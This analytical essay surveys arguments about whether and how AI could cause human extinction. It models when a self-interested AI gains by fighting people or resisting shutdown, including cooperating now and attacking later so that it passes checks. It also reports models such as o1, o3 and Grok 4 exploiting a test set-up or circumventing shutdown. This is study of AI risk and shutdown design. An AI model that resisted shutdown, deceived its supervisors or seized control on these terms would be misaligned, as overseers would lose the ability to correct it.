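The RAND team examined three methods people already know about. The Existential Risk Observatory objects that a superintelligence would have no reason to limit itself to them. Yampolskiy told Gizmodo that such a system would find "some unknown unknown solution" to whatever goal people gave it. MIRI agrees that nobody can predict the specifics today, but denies that this ignorance makes a good outcome as likely as a bad one.

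We can often predict who will win without knowing how. An amateur can expect to lose to Stockfish at chess, for example, without knowing which moves it will play. But no amount of intelligence can beat a careful opponent at noughts and crosses, because the game has no winning strategy. The argument that an AI could kill everyone by some unknown method therefore assumes that the task is more like chess. The RAND team's result about greenhouse gases supports this assumption by suggesting that at least one physical method exists, but it doesn't show that an AI could carry it out against people trying to stop it.

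### Extinction without an attack

An AI might also kill people as a side effect of using the world's resources for its own ends, as Soares argued on Clearer Thinking. AISafety.info uses this point to answer the argument that remote groups would survive. Such groups might escape a deliberate attack because they posed no threat to an AI, but they could not escape an industry that covered or overheated the Earth's surface.

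A rough calculation shows how growth in energy use could kill everyone. People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. After 13 doublings, energy use would exceed 160,000 terawatts. If the energy came from a source such as nuclear fusion, nearly all of it would end up as extra heat, and the planet would become tens of degrees hotter. Even people in the most remote places could not escape the heat. Thirteen doublings would take about 450 years if energy use doubled every 35 years, which would give people plenty of time to object, but only 13 years if it doubled every year.

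*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes another route, in which robots gain legal rights and come to dominate the economy, much as Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will. Landowners then earn more from solar panels and machinery than from crops. Food runs short, pollution that does not harm machines builds up, and most of the remaining humans starve within a few years of the end of farming. Nobody sets out to kill humanity, though robots kill some violent protesters.

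This is a story about what could happen, and its dates, such as 2030 for robots joining the workforce as legal persons, are not forecasts. "Omnicide" in the title also includes the death of almost all humans, so the calculation of how many people would survive still applies. People who grow their own food on land that machines don't need could survive the end of commercial farming, unless industry kept expanding.

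Richards and colleagues use the spread of plants in the Late Devonian to show that intelligence does not decide which species survive, but the example also illustrates the danger of side effects. More than 350 million years ago, plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped cause a mass extinction that killed three quarters of all species, without any intent to do so. The RAND team's claim that extinction requires intent may therefore hold for the three scenarios it studied, but it does not hold in general.

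### Near-term systems and superintelligence

The RAND argument works well for systems like today's. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. They would need to be much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The systems that broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026 showed some of these abilities, but breaking into a computer is very different from running the mines and power stations that keep computers working. As long as AI needs people for that, killing nearly everyone would also disable the AI, and the survivors would have time to recover. A near-term AI is therefore very unlikely to cause extinction on its own, though it could still contribute to a catastrophe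 that killed billions.

The argument is much weaker for a superintelligence with its own industry. It would already have two of the four things on RAND's list, control of physical systems and the ability to operate without people, and it would not need the objective of causing extinction if its growth made the Earth uninhabitable. How many humans there are and how widely they are spread would then matter very little. AISafety.info lists the ways people might still survive: nobody builds a superintelligence, its builders align it or keep it under control, somebody stops it partway through a takeover, or it cares about people just enough to leave them room.

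## Whether an AI indifferent to humans would leave them alive

An AI that ran its own mines and power stations would not need human workers, but that alone would not give it a reason to kill people. Much of the dispute about what it would do concerns an AI indifferent to people, one that neither values nor opposes their survival. Soares discusses this case in his essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote a long reply.

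### Resources, rivals and side effects

Soares argues that an indifferent AI would harvest anything that yields more resources than the harvesting uses, including plants, animals and people, however much it could get elsewhere. This is his reply to the common suggestion that an AI would mine asteroids and ignore the Earth because space contains far more energy and material. If I remember correctly, Soares estimates that a square metre of the biosphere holds about ten times the energy that a square metre receives from sunlight in a day. All life on Earth would then hold about ten days' worth of the planet's sunlight, which collectors around the whole sun could gather in less than a thousandth of a second. The biosphere would therefore matter as fuel only to an AI that had just begun to expand.

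People who have built one superintelligence could also build a rival to it, and Soares thinks that killing them would be easier than monitoring them forever. Christiano replies that a very powerful AI could use less than a trillionth of its resources to make serious trouble from humans extremely unlikely without killing them. A weaker AI in the middle of a takeover might kill many people because it had no other reliable way to stop them from resisting.

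Finally, people could die as a side effect. If an AI built a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around the sun, the Earth would freeze. Christiano thinks climate damage from rapid industrial growth is a more plausible danger.

The arguments about resources and rivals are examples of instrumental convergence, so they apply to almost any goal. But they assume that nothing in the AI's goals favours keeping people alive. Soares acknowledges this and writes that the essay explains only what an indifferent AI would do. The claim that a real AI would be indifferent needs a separate argument.

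### The price of sunlight

Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argue that an AI with even slight concern for people would spare them, because doing so would take so little of its resources. In a cruder version of the argument, which doesn't assume any concern for people, an AI would leave the Earth its sunlight simply because the sun is so big. Yudkowsky argues against the cruder version in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*.

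The sun shines equally in all directions. By the time its light reaches us, it has spread over a sphere with a radius of d = 1.5 × 10^11 metres. The Earth has a radius of r = 6.4 × 10^6 metres and blocks a disc of that sphere, so its share of the light is

πr² / 4πd² = r² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10^−10,

or about 4.5 parts in 10 billion. Yudkowsky compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but being able to afford something is not a reason to buy it.

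A simple model shows how much an AI would have to care about human survival to spare people. Suppose it gives a weight of w to human survival and 1 − w to the share of the sun's output that it collects. If it takes everything, people die and it scores 1 − w. If it gives up a fraction c of the output to leave the Earth its light, it scores (1 − w)(1 − c) + w. Sparing people scores higher if w > (1 − w)c. For numbers this small, that means w must be larger than about c. The table gives gains and losses in billionths of the AI's maximum score.

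| Weight on human survival | Gain from sparing people | Loss of sunlight | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1,000 | 0.45 | Spare them |
| One in a billion | 1 | 0.45 | Spare them |
| One in 10 billion | 0.1 | 0.45 | Take the light |
| Zero | 0 | 0.45 | Take the light |

An AI that gives humans zero weight would take Earth's sunlight even if that light were worth a billion times less, so Yudkowsky is right that the sun's size would not protect humans from an indifferent AI. But a weight of one in a billion is enough for the AI to leave the light alone, and Christiano and Greenblatt are writing about AIs that care at least that much.

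Keeping people alive could take even less energy than the Earth receives from the sun. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, or about 2 parts in 10^15 of the sun's output. Growing their food on farms would take far more, because plants capture only a small part of the sunlight. An AI that used as few resources as possible to keep people alive might not keep the Earth habitable. As Greenblatt points out in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, it could boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter.

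Yudkowsky also has to assume that some AI would want all the sunlight. He cites a test of hacking skills in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a computer and retrieve a hidden text. The target computer failed to start, so o1 found a flaw in the test set-up, started a new copy of the target and made it print the text. Yudkowsky argues that training on hard problems produces this persistence, and that a company whose AI settled for a single solar panel would build another AI. The o1 episode is weak evidence that an AI would want unlimited resources, since the task ended once the model had the text. The argument about companies is stronger, because if they build many AIs, only one of them has to want all the sunlight.

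### Why time may cost more than light

For an AI that plans to spread through space, the main drawback of sparing people is probably delay. Industry that grew as fast as possible would make the Earth uninhabitable, so the AI would have to build more slowly or somewhere else. Christiano guesses that this would delay it by about a month, and Greenblatt thinks the delay would very likely be under a year.

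Delay leaves an AI with fewer resources because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi 2024) cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that a year's delay loses about 3 galaxies, or one in 5 billion of those within reach. A month's delay would lose one part in 60 billion. That is a smaller fraction than the Earth's share of sunlight, but it amounts to a quarter of a galaxy, or roughly 25 billion stars. Christiano estimates that sparing people would take between one part in a billion and one in a trillion of the AI's resources in total.

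At the start, when the Earth holds nearly everything the AI has, leaving people half of the planet's land and energy would mean giving up half its resources. A patient AI with no rivals would still lose very little in the long run. If its industry doubled every month, starting with half as much would set it back by one month, and it would lose only one part in 60 billion of the resources it could eventually reach.

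An impatient AI would lose far more by waiting. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, a month's delay reduces the value of everything after it by about 0.9%, so the AI would have to care about people roughly 500 million times as much as a patient one would to wait.

Competition has a similar effect. Suppose two equal AIs each double their industry every month and race to claim the same territory. If one pauses for a month to protect people, its rival will be twice as large from then on, and the share of the territory going to the AI that paused will fall from a half to a third. Christiano thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Greenblatt adds that an AI might care slightly about humans but never act on it, as happens with the smallest priorities of large organisations.

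### Whether an AI would care slightly

A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. Christiano says people would pay much more than that for many things that matter little to most of them, such as respecting gods they think probably don't exist. An AI's preferences would come from a messy training process too, so he doubts anyone can be confident that it would care nothing for the civilisation that built it. Soares replies that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care about something resembling humans, but expects it would replace us with an improved imitation.

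Christiano acknowledges that his argument can also support the opposite conclusion. If sparing people takes almost none of an AI's resources, a very slight preference against them would be enough to lead the AI to kill them, and so would a slight preference for using the Earth as a data centre.

One commenter on Greenblatt's notes objected that caring slightly about something does not mean spending a small share of one's resources on it. A shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Whether an AI that cares slightly about humans would keep them alive therefore depends on how much it cares. By Ord's figures, an AI could reach about 15 billion galaxies, so if it put a weight of one in a billion on human survival, it would give up 15 galaxies to keep people alive. If it valued people at one star, it would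 let them die, even though it would still prefer a universe with people to the same universe without them.

Greenblatt answered that he means a concern the AI would give up resources for, however many it had. He thinks such concern is natural, since even people who try to maximise total welfare would probably not kill everyone on a planet to gain an extra galaxy. His critics think this is a human habit and a poor guide to what training produces. Nobody has evidence about the preferences of an AI powerful enough to face that choice, so the disagreement is mostly about which analogy to trust.

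In the notes, Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that an AI which had taken over would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a small motivation would not be enough. Together, these estimates give about a 70% chance that the AI would have a motivation sufficient to keep people alive. The 85% includes cases in which the AI expects payment from someone else who values humans, such as an alien civilisation. He later put the chance that an AI would care enough for its own reasons at about 35%. A commenter on Redwood Research's site accepted the structure of the argument but put the chance of even slight concern from any source at no more than 10–15%.

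These estimates leave out human resistance to the AI's growth. Levin, in a reply to Greenblatt, thinks people would fight back unless the AI disempowered them almost instantly, and therefore expects either relatively few deaths or complete extinction. If Levin is right, sparing people would also require the AI to deal with their resistance, which may take much more of its resources than leaving them their sunlight.

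### What comparative advantage guarantees

The hope that an AI would trade with people rests on comparative advantage, which Yudkowsky illustrates with two imaginary countries that make hot dogs and buns.

| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania. But Freedonia could make 2.25 buns in the time it takes to make a hot dog, while Sylvania could make only 1.5. Suppose each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, both get what they want. Freedonia now works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

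The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on the assumption that Sylvania's workers stay alive even if no one trades with them. Suppose a person needs one unit of energy to live and can use it to produce goods worth 2, while an AI can use the same unit to produce goods worth 1,000. AIs competing for energy will bid its price up to nearly 1,000. The person earns 2, which buys about one five-hundredth of the energy they need, so they starve.

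The result changes if the person owns energy. Someone with two units can live on one and sell the other for nearly 1,000. But an AI gains 1,000 by taking a unit. If it leaves the unit with its owner, it can gain at most the 2 that the owner produces. An indifferent AI will therefore respect ownership only if the drawbacks of taking the energy amount to at least 998. A critic of Yudkowsky's essay argues that the drawbacks could be large, because people would resist, the law might punish theft, and other AIs would distrust a thief. These are reasons to expect trade, but they don't follow from comparative advantage.

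Soares also objects to relying on trade, arguing that an AI would stop trading with people once it could turn their atoms into a better trading partner. This assumes that the conversion would take few resources and that nobody could stop the AI.

### Wages in an economy with AGI

Economists have reached related conclusions by modelling wages in markets where nobody steals. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AGI can do any work if it has enough compute, meaning computing resources and, for physical work, the energy to run machines. It distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, which must grow for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality. Since compute grows and the supply of human labour does not, leaving any bottleneck to people alone would hold back the whole economy. Machines therefore end up doing some of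 every kind of bottleneck work, even where people have a comparative advantage.

If all work is a bottleneck, total output becomes

Y = A(Q + H),

where Q is the compute in machines, H is the extra compute that would be needed to replace every worker, and A is the output from one unit of compute. A worker earns the value of the compute that they save. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^21 operations per second for all of today's computers and 10^16 to 10^18 for one brain. Taking the lower figure, 8 billion people are worth 8 × 10^25 operations per second, about 80,000 times as much as the machines. If machines reached 10^30, labour's share of income would be only about 0.008%, and it would keep falling towards zero.

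A tiny share of a huge economy can still be a good income, and Restrepo expects average wages to be higher than before AGI. But Fortune (2026) quotes him as attaching a condition, that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. The energy example shows why this condition matters. The AI needs only one five-hundredth of a unit to do the person's work, so an employer saves only that much energy by hiring the person and will pay no more than that. A wage covers the energy a worker needs to live only if a machine would use at least that much to do the same job. Restrepo's equations take the number of workers as given, so they do not determine whether those workers can afford to eat.

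In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) argues that wages could fall below the minimum needed to sustain life, because AGI could replace people in every task, including any new ones. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that Barnett gives this fall in wages a 33% chance of happening within 20 years and a 67% chance within a century.

In other models, the effect on wages depends mainly on how easily AGI can replace workers. *The Future of Work and Capital* (2025) measures this with the elasticity of substitution, a number that is higher when employers can more easily swap human and AGI labour. When it is below 1, AGI makes human workers more productive and can raise their wages, and when it is above 1, human wages fall relative to what AGI earns. The elasticity can change over time. In *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025), wages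 first rise while AGI complements workers, then stagnate or collapse as it replaces them. The economist Anton Korinek describes a similar path in the talk *The economics of transformative AI*, where wages rise until automation reaches a threshold and then fall suddenly. Rising wages in the early years of AGI would therefore be poor evidence that people could live on their wages later.

People may not need wages if they have other income. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, accept that full automation will probably make wages collapse, but expect most people to become much richer through investments and other income. They run a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in this conclusion. It depends on people owning enough assets, or receiving enough from those who do, and on AIs continuing to respect their claims. An indifferent AI would have no reason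 of its own to respect those claims if it had the power to ignore them.

### Sparing humans in case it is a test

An AI indifferent to humans might still spare them if it expected a reward. Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* (2021) argues that such an AI may be living in a simulation built to test how it treats humans. Rolf Nelson made a similar proposal in 2007, promising that if people ever built a friendly AI, it would simulate hostile ones and switch off any that destroyed humanity. A real hostile AI could then not rule out being one of the simulations. Turchin suggests that an AI devote a millionth of its resources to benevolence, which would give people the energy of 100,000 stars if the AI controlled a galaxy.

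Let p be the probability that the AI is in such a test, B the reward for passing, and c the cost of sparing people if the world is real. Sparing them has the higher expected value if

pB > (1 − p)c.

In the most detailed version, Matolcsi proposes that a future civilisation with an aligned superintelligence should run these tests and give 10 real planets to any AI that leaves humans the Earth. The AI risks one planet to gain ten, so it should spare humans if the probability that it is being tested is above 1/11 (about 9%). For an AI whose main goal is to keep running, a probability of about one in a million is enough if failing the test means being switched off and sparing humans takes a millionth of its resources.

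Turchin thinks the chance that an AI is in a simulation is probably above 50%. But most simulations might have nothing to do with kindness to humans. If the chance of being in a simulation is 50% and one simulation in a hundred rewards kindness, then p, the chance of being in a simulation that rewards kindness, is only 0.5%. The reward would then have to be about 200 planets instead of ten.

Soares, whose objections Matolcsi discusses, asks why the simulators would not instead reward an AI for pursuing its own goals well. If tests that reward ruthlessness are as likely as tests that reward kindness, and the rewards are equal, they cancel out, leaving the AI with only the disadvantages of sparing people. Turchin answers that the choices are not symmetrical, because an AI can spare people now and kill them later, but cannot bring them back once it has killed them. This is a good reason to wait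 if the AI loses little by waiting, but it is less persuasive if the AI is racing a rival or the simulators might reward speed.

The reward also has to come from civilisations that succeed in aligning their AI. Suppose that civilisations like ours succeed with probability s and then set aside a fraction f of their resources for rewards, and that an unaligned AI gives up a fraction c of its own resources by sparing humans. An AI that values all resources equally gains by sparing them if sf > (1 − s)c. Matolcsi thinks people would readily give one part in 10 million. If sparing humans delays the AI by a year and it loses one part in 5 billion of its resources, s has to be above about 0.2%. If expanding alien civilisations raise the loss from that year to one part in 100 million, which Matolcsi treats as an upper limit, s has to be above 9%.

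Soares raises the possibility that failure is nearly certain from our present position, with success as unlikely as winning 75 coin tosses in a row, or about one in 4 × 10^22. At those odds, the survivors could not offer enough even if they gave away everything they had. Matolcsi replies that the relevant figure is the success rate of civilisations broadly like ours, including more careful ones, rather than our own chances from today, though neither writer has a way to measure that rate.

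The calculation also has no effect on an AI that ignores it. Matolcsi accepts that an AI might dismiss the idea and prefer a real planet to a hypothetical reward. To address this, Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, proposes giving AIs a belief system in which someone outside the simulation is always watching. He draws on research suggesting that psychopaths behave better if they believe they are constantly observed and cannot escape the consequences. In the model, this amounts to raising p directly. The belief might restrain an AI for a while, but a more capable one could examine it and reject it.

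Even an AI that accepted the argument might kill many people while taking power. Matolcsi warns that it could use weapons of mass destruction if they were the surest way to win, because a slightly better chance of controlling the reachable universe would be worth far more to it than ten planets.

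## When a self-interested AI gains by fighting humans

An AI that cares only about its own reward still has to take people into account while they can switch it off. In a model published in January 2026, Saklakov compares the reward such an AI gets by living with that risk to the reward it gets by ending it. "Fighting" in the model means anything that permanently ends human control over the AI, from disabling an off switch to using force.

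### The value of peace and the value of fighting

Time passes in steps, and the model has four quantities:

- r, the reward the AI earns in each step while it is running
- γ, its discount factor per step
- p, the chance in each step that people switch it off for good, after which it earns nothing
- C, the one-time cost of fighting, measured in reward

A peaceful AI earns r now. With probability 1 − p it is still running at the next step, where it faces the same prospects again, discounted by γ. The value of peace V therefore satisfies V = r + γ(1 − p)V, so

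V(peace) = r / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

An AI that fights pays C and earns nothing in the current step. Saklakov assumes that it always wins, so it then earns r in every later step without risk. That stream is worth γr + γ²r + γ³r and so on, which gives

V(fight) = −C + γr / (1 − γ).

The incentive to fight is V(fight) minus V(peace). If r is 1, it is positive whenever C is less than

C\* = γ / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

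If γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, peace is worth 1/0.0199, or 50.25, and fighting is worth 99 before its cost. The AI fights if the cost is below 48.75, or nearly 49 steps' worth of reward. The table shows three other cases.

| γ | p | Value of peace | Value of fighting, before its cost | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 50.25 | 99 | 48.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 5.26 | 9 | 3.74 |
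| 0.999 | 0.01 | 91 | 999 | 908 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 1 | None |

Patience matters most. With the same 1% risk of shutdown, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the AI willing to give up almost nineteen times as much reward to fight, and no fixed loss would deter an AI that was patient enough. The impatient AI in the last row would not fight even if it lost nothing else by doing so, because fighting uses up a step it could use to earn reward. The philosopher Elliott Thornley found the same pattern with different assumptions in *The Shutdown Problem*, where more patient agents make greater sacrifices to influence whether anyone presses their shutdown button.

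### Changing the assumptions

Suppose the AI wins with probability q and gets nothing if it loses. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, fighting is then worth 99q − C. Even if C is zero, the AI gains by fighting only if q is above 50.25/99, or about 0.51. If C is 10, q must be above about 0.61. Doubt about winning deters a very patient AI much less. At γ = 0.999 and C = 0, the AI gains by fighting if its chance of winning is above about 9%, because it expects people to switch it off sooner or later.

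The incentive to fight also depends on p, the chance at each step that people switch the AI off. If they never did, peace would be worth 100 at γ = 0.99, and fighting at most 99. When fighting has no cost, the incentive disappears once p falls below ((1 − γ)/γ)², or about one chance in 10,000 per step. People who used their off switch that rarely would have given up most of its value. With a fighting cost C of 10, p only has to fall below about 0.0012, or 12 in 10,000.

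Saklakov also assumes that an AI gains nothing by waiting, and acknowledges that this would change if waiting made a takeover easier. Suppose the AI in the same case has a 30% chance of winning today but will have a 90% chance in 20 steps. Fighting today is worth about 30 and permanent peace is worth 50.25, but cooperating for 20 steps and then fighting is worth about 76. This AI would behave well for now and pass any check of whether it gains by attacking today.

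The passage of time could also help people. In *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, Potapov (2026) replied to Saklakov that an AI could escape human control without fighting, by cooperating while it built its own industry in space. While the AI relied on factories on Earth, a war would cut it off from them, so C would be high and the AI would gain from peace. As it became independent, p would fall towards zero.

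Potapov gives no figures, but we can calculate some from Saklakov's formulas. If p stays at 0.01 for 20 steps and then drops to zero, peace is worth about 83.5 to the AI instead of 50.25. The AI would then fight only if fighting cost less than 15.5 or, if fighting cost nothing, only if it had at least an 84% chance of winning. The exit therefore greatly reduces the incentive to fight but doesn't always remove it. It also leaves people with an AI they can no longer stop. Potapov accepts this, and argues only that the AI would by then have fewer reasons to attack and that what it did next would depend on alignment. An AI that also wanted the Earth's matter would still have a reason to attack.

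### Whether peace can be stable

Because people can also attack first, Saklakov adds a game in which people either trust the AI or try to shut it down before it acts, while the AI either cooperates or fights. Each cell below gives people's payoff first, then the AI's.

| | AI cooperates | AI fights |
|---|---|---|
| People trust it | High; high | Very low; V(fight) |
| People strike first | Moderate; 0 | Low; low |

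Saklakov's main theorem is that a stable peaceful equilibrium can exist if the AI's incentive to fight is negative, but not if it is zero or positive.

The table supports the theorem when the incentive is positive, because an AI that people trust would then gain by attacking, but not when the incentive is exactly zero. At zero, the AI gains nothing by attacking, and people do better by trusting a cooperative AI than by destroying it. Neither side would gain by changing its choice alone, so trust and cooperation form an equilibrium. The theorem holds in this case only if "stable" means that each side would lose by changing. The error matters little, since an incentive of exactly zero is unlikely.

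The paper has a larger gap in its account of what happens instead of peace. Saklakov concludes that people will strike and the AI will fight. But an AI that people strike first gets a payoff of 0 if it gives in and "low" if it resists, and Saklakov does not specify whether "low" is more or less than 0. If it is less, no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, because the AI does best by attacking people who trust it and giving in to people who strike, while people do best by striking an AI that attacks and trusting one that gives in.

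In the only equilibrium, both sides then choose at random. Suppose people's payoffs are 10 for peace, 0 for shutting down a cooperative AI, −10 for open conflict and −90 for a takeover. The AI's payoffs are 50 for peace, 100 for a takeover, 0 for a quiet shutdown and −10 for open conflict. People then strike first five times in six, and the AI fights one time in nine. Both hold back in about 15% of cases, so the result is bad but war isn't inevitable.

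The same numbers explain why Saklakov thinks people must be able to see that an AI is aligned. Trusting it is better for them only if they think the chance that it will fight is below one in nine. If they rate a takeover at −10,000, the chance must be below one in 1,000, so they would destroy a safe AI if they thought it had a 1% chance of attacking.

Even the theorem's worst case does not prove extinction. If people strike first and win, they survive but lose the AI. If the AI wins, nobody can switch it off any more, but the model does not specify whether anyone is still alive, and the AI's reward is the same either way.

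### "Almost all reward functions"

Saklakov cites the power-seeking theorems by Turner and colleagues to argue that for "almost all reward functions" the best strategy is to avoid or prevent shutdown. The theorems do not support "almost all", because their "most" can mean as little as half. Even when the AI has many alternatives to shutdown, some share of the rearranged rewards in any fixed, finite world can still favour shutdown, but Saklakov's proof sketch treats that share as smaller than any positive number.

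In separate footnotes, Saklakov credits the stronger result to a paper on off switches by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues and to a paper by Turner and colleagues, but neither paper proves it.

An AI can also have an incentive to avoid shutdown without having one to fight humans. In Saklakov's model, fighting is the only sure way to avoid shutdown, and whether the AI gains by it depends on γ, p and C. The incentive to fight is negative in four of the six examples in the paper's table. The formula is therefore better evidence than the proposition about reward functions, because it identifies when an AI would gain by fighting.

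### Designing an AI that accepts shutdown

Saklakov also proves that an aligned AI never fights, but the proof assumes this result by defining an aligned AI as one for which fighting carries a penalty larger than any possible gain. The formula is more useful for calculating how large the penalty must be. At a 1% risk of shutdown, a penalty worth 50 steps of reward is enough for an AI with a discount factor of 0.99, but an AI with a discount factor of 0.999 needs a penalty worth more than 900 steps. The designers would also have to make the AI apply the penalty to every way of taking control, including quiet ones such as deceiving its supervisors.

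Another approach is to change how much the AI values shutdown. In Saklakov's model, the AI gets nothing once people switch it off. Suppose it instead valued each step after shutdown at r. At γ = 0.99, peace would then be worth 100 whatever people did, and fighting would be worth at most 99, so the AI would have no reason to resist.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses going further and making shutdown the AI's main goal. An AI that became powerful enough to escape human control would then use its power to turn itself off. Conitzer points out that the AI must not do this by blowing up the world, or first create other powerful AIs to make sure it stays off. An AI with this goal could therefore still cause extinction.

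*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines a less extreme design by Cullen and colleagues, who trained simple agents to collect coins on a grid without preferring a longer life to a shorter one. The agents learned to collect nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had, and chose how long to run roughly at random. Thorstad objects that this gives up too much, because an agent that could collect a thousand extra coins by running for three more steps would still be as likely to stop early as to continue. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how likely an ordinary agent is to resist shutdown when it matters.

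### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, tried to give an AI a positive reason to keep its off switch. Their AI wants whatever a particular human wants but is unsure what that is. It has a plan whose value to the human is U, and it can do one of three things:

- act at once, bypassing the human, which yields U
- switch itself off, which yields 0
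- defer, which means proposing the plan and letting the human either allow it or switch the AI off

Suppose the plan is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting yields 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, and switching off yields 0. If the AI defers to a human who knows what the plan is worth, the human allows a good plan and blocks a bad one. Deferring therefore yields 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 on average, the best of the three.

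Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, in general, an AI never does worse by deferring to a rational human than by acting or switching itself off. The human stops any plan that would have a negative result, making the result 0, and lets plans with positive results go ahead. Deferring is strictly better whenever the AI thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

This works only if the human's choice carries information. If the human decided by coin toss whether to press the switch, deferring would yield only half of 0.2, and the AI would do better to act. In Saklakov's model, people likewise shut the AI down at a fixed rate p whatever it is doing, so it learns nothing from a shutdown about whether its plan was good. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the same distinction: an agent that treats its goal as settled and human intervention as interference has a reason to remove the veto, while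 one that is rightly uncertain about its goal, and knows that the goal comes from people, has a reason to keep the veto.

The two models therefore do not contradict each other. The off-switch game assumes the AI wants what the human wants, so its results are no reassurance about an AI that is indifferent to people. The game addresses a narrower worry, that even a well-meaning AI would resist shutdown because it can't help anyone once it is off.

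### When deferring stops paying

The AI has less reason to defer as it becomes more certain that the plan is good. If the chance rises from 0.6 to 0.99, acting yields 0.98 and deferring yields 0.99, so the advantage of deferring falls from 0.4 to 0.01. If the AI is completely certain, the advantage is zero.

Human error can change whether the AI gains by deferring. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. When the stakes are +1 and −1, deferring is better than acting only if e is smaller than the AI's own chance of being wrong. An AI that is 60% sure of its plan defers to anyone who errs less than 40% of the time, while one that is 99% sure defers only to someone who errs less than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that an AI is sometimes right not to defer, since nobody should give a toddler an off switch for the self-driving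 car taking her to preschool. But an overconfident AI would also ignore people who were right. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that if people are not perfectly rational, an AI must be uncertain to leave its off switch working.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that even a little human error can make an AI do better by acting without asking. In its example, an AI assistant thinks that a hotel booking is worth between −10 and 90 to its owner, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking an owner who always answers correctly is worth 40.5. If the owner gives a misleading answer more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant does better to book without asking. People misspeak, lie and deceive themselves, so they could easily exceed that rate.

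Neth argues that this undermines the purpose of the game. Designers turned to uncertain AIs because they could not write down human goals correctly. If the AI defers only when its initial beliefs about those goals are suitable, the designers have to get those beliefs right instead, which may be just as hard. An AI might also hear the answer and then ignore it. Neth grants that an AI might still defer most of the time, but a single failure could be irreversible.

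The hotel example makes deferring look fragile partly because a bad booking does little harm. Suppose a plan is worth +1 with probability 0.99 and −50 with probability 0.01. Acting without deferring is worth 0.49 on average, and the AI should defer unless the human errs more than about a third of the time. Extinction would be far worse than −50 to an AI that cared about people, so such an AI should tolerate a great deal of human error before risking extinction. Thorstad adds that an urgent request to stop is evidence that something terrible may happen if the AI continues. This answers much of Neth's objection for an AI that takes the warning seriously, but not for one that thinks the danger has almost no chance of occurring.

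Differences in knowledge can also stop an AI from deferring, even to a perfectly rational human. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), an AI has code for deleting files. Only the human knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the AI knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

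| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the best the human can do is allow the code on the new system and block it on the old one, which yields an average of 1. The pair do better if the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which yields 7/4. If the AI could tell the human everything it knew, it could always defer without loss. But Garber and colleagues also found cases in which limited communication, or a better-informed human, made the AI defer less. A superintelligence would know much that it could not explain to people in the time available, so this problem would probably grow with its abilities.

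Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an AI with more doubt than the evidence justifies becomes less useful, especially when it has many options, so designers cannot solve all this by making the AI as uncertain as possible. They also assumed that the off switch is the AI's only source of information about what people want. An AI with other sources might disable the switch, study people, and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the solution to any set of beliefs and any pattern of human error, but the AI's choice still depends on those beliefs and errors.

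Experiments on language models fit neither theory neatly. Thorstad describes a study by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind later found that clearer instructions on how to comply eliminated resistance in three leading models.

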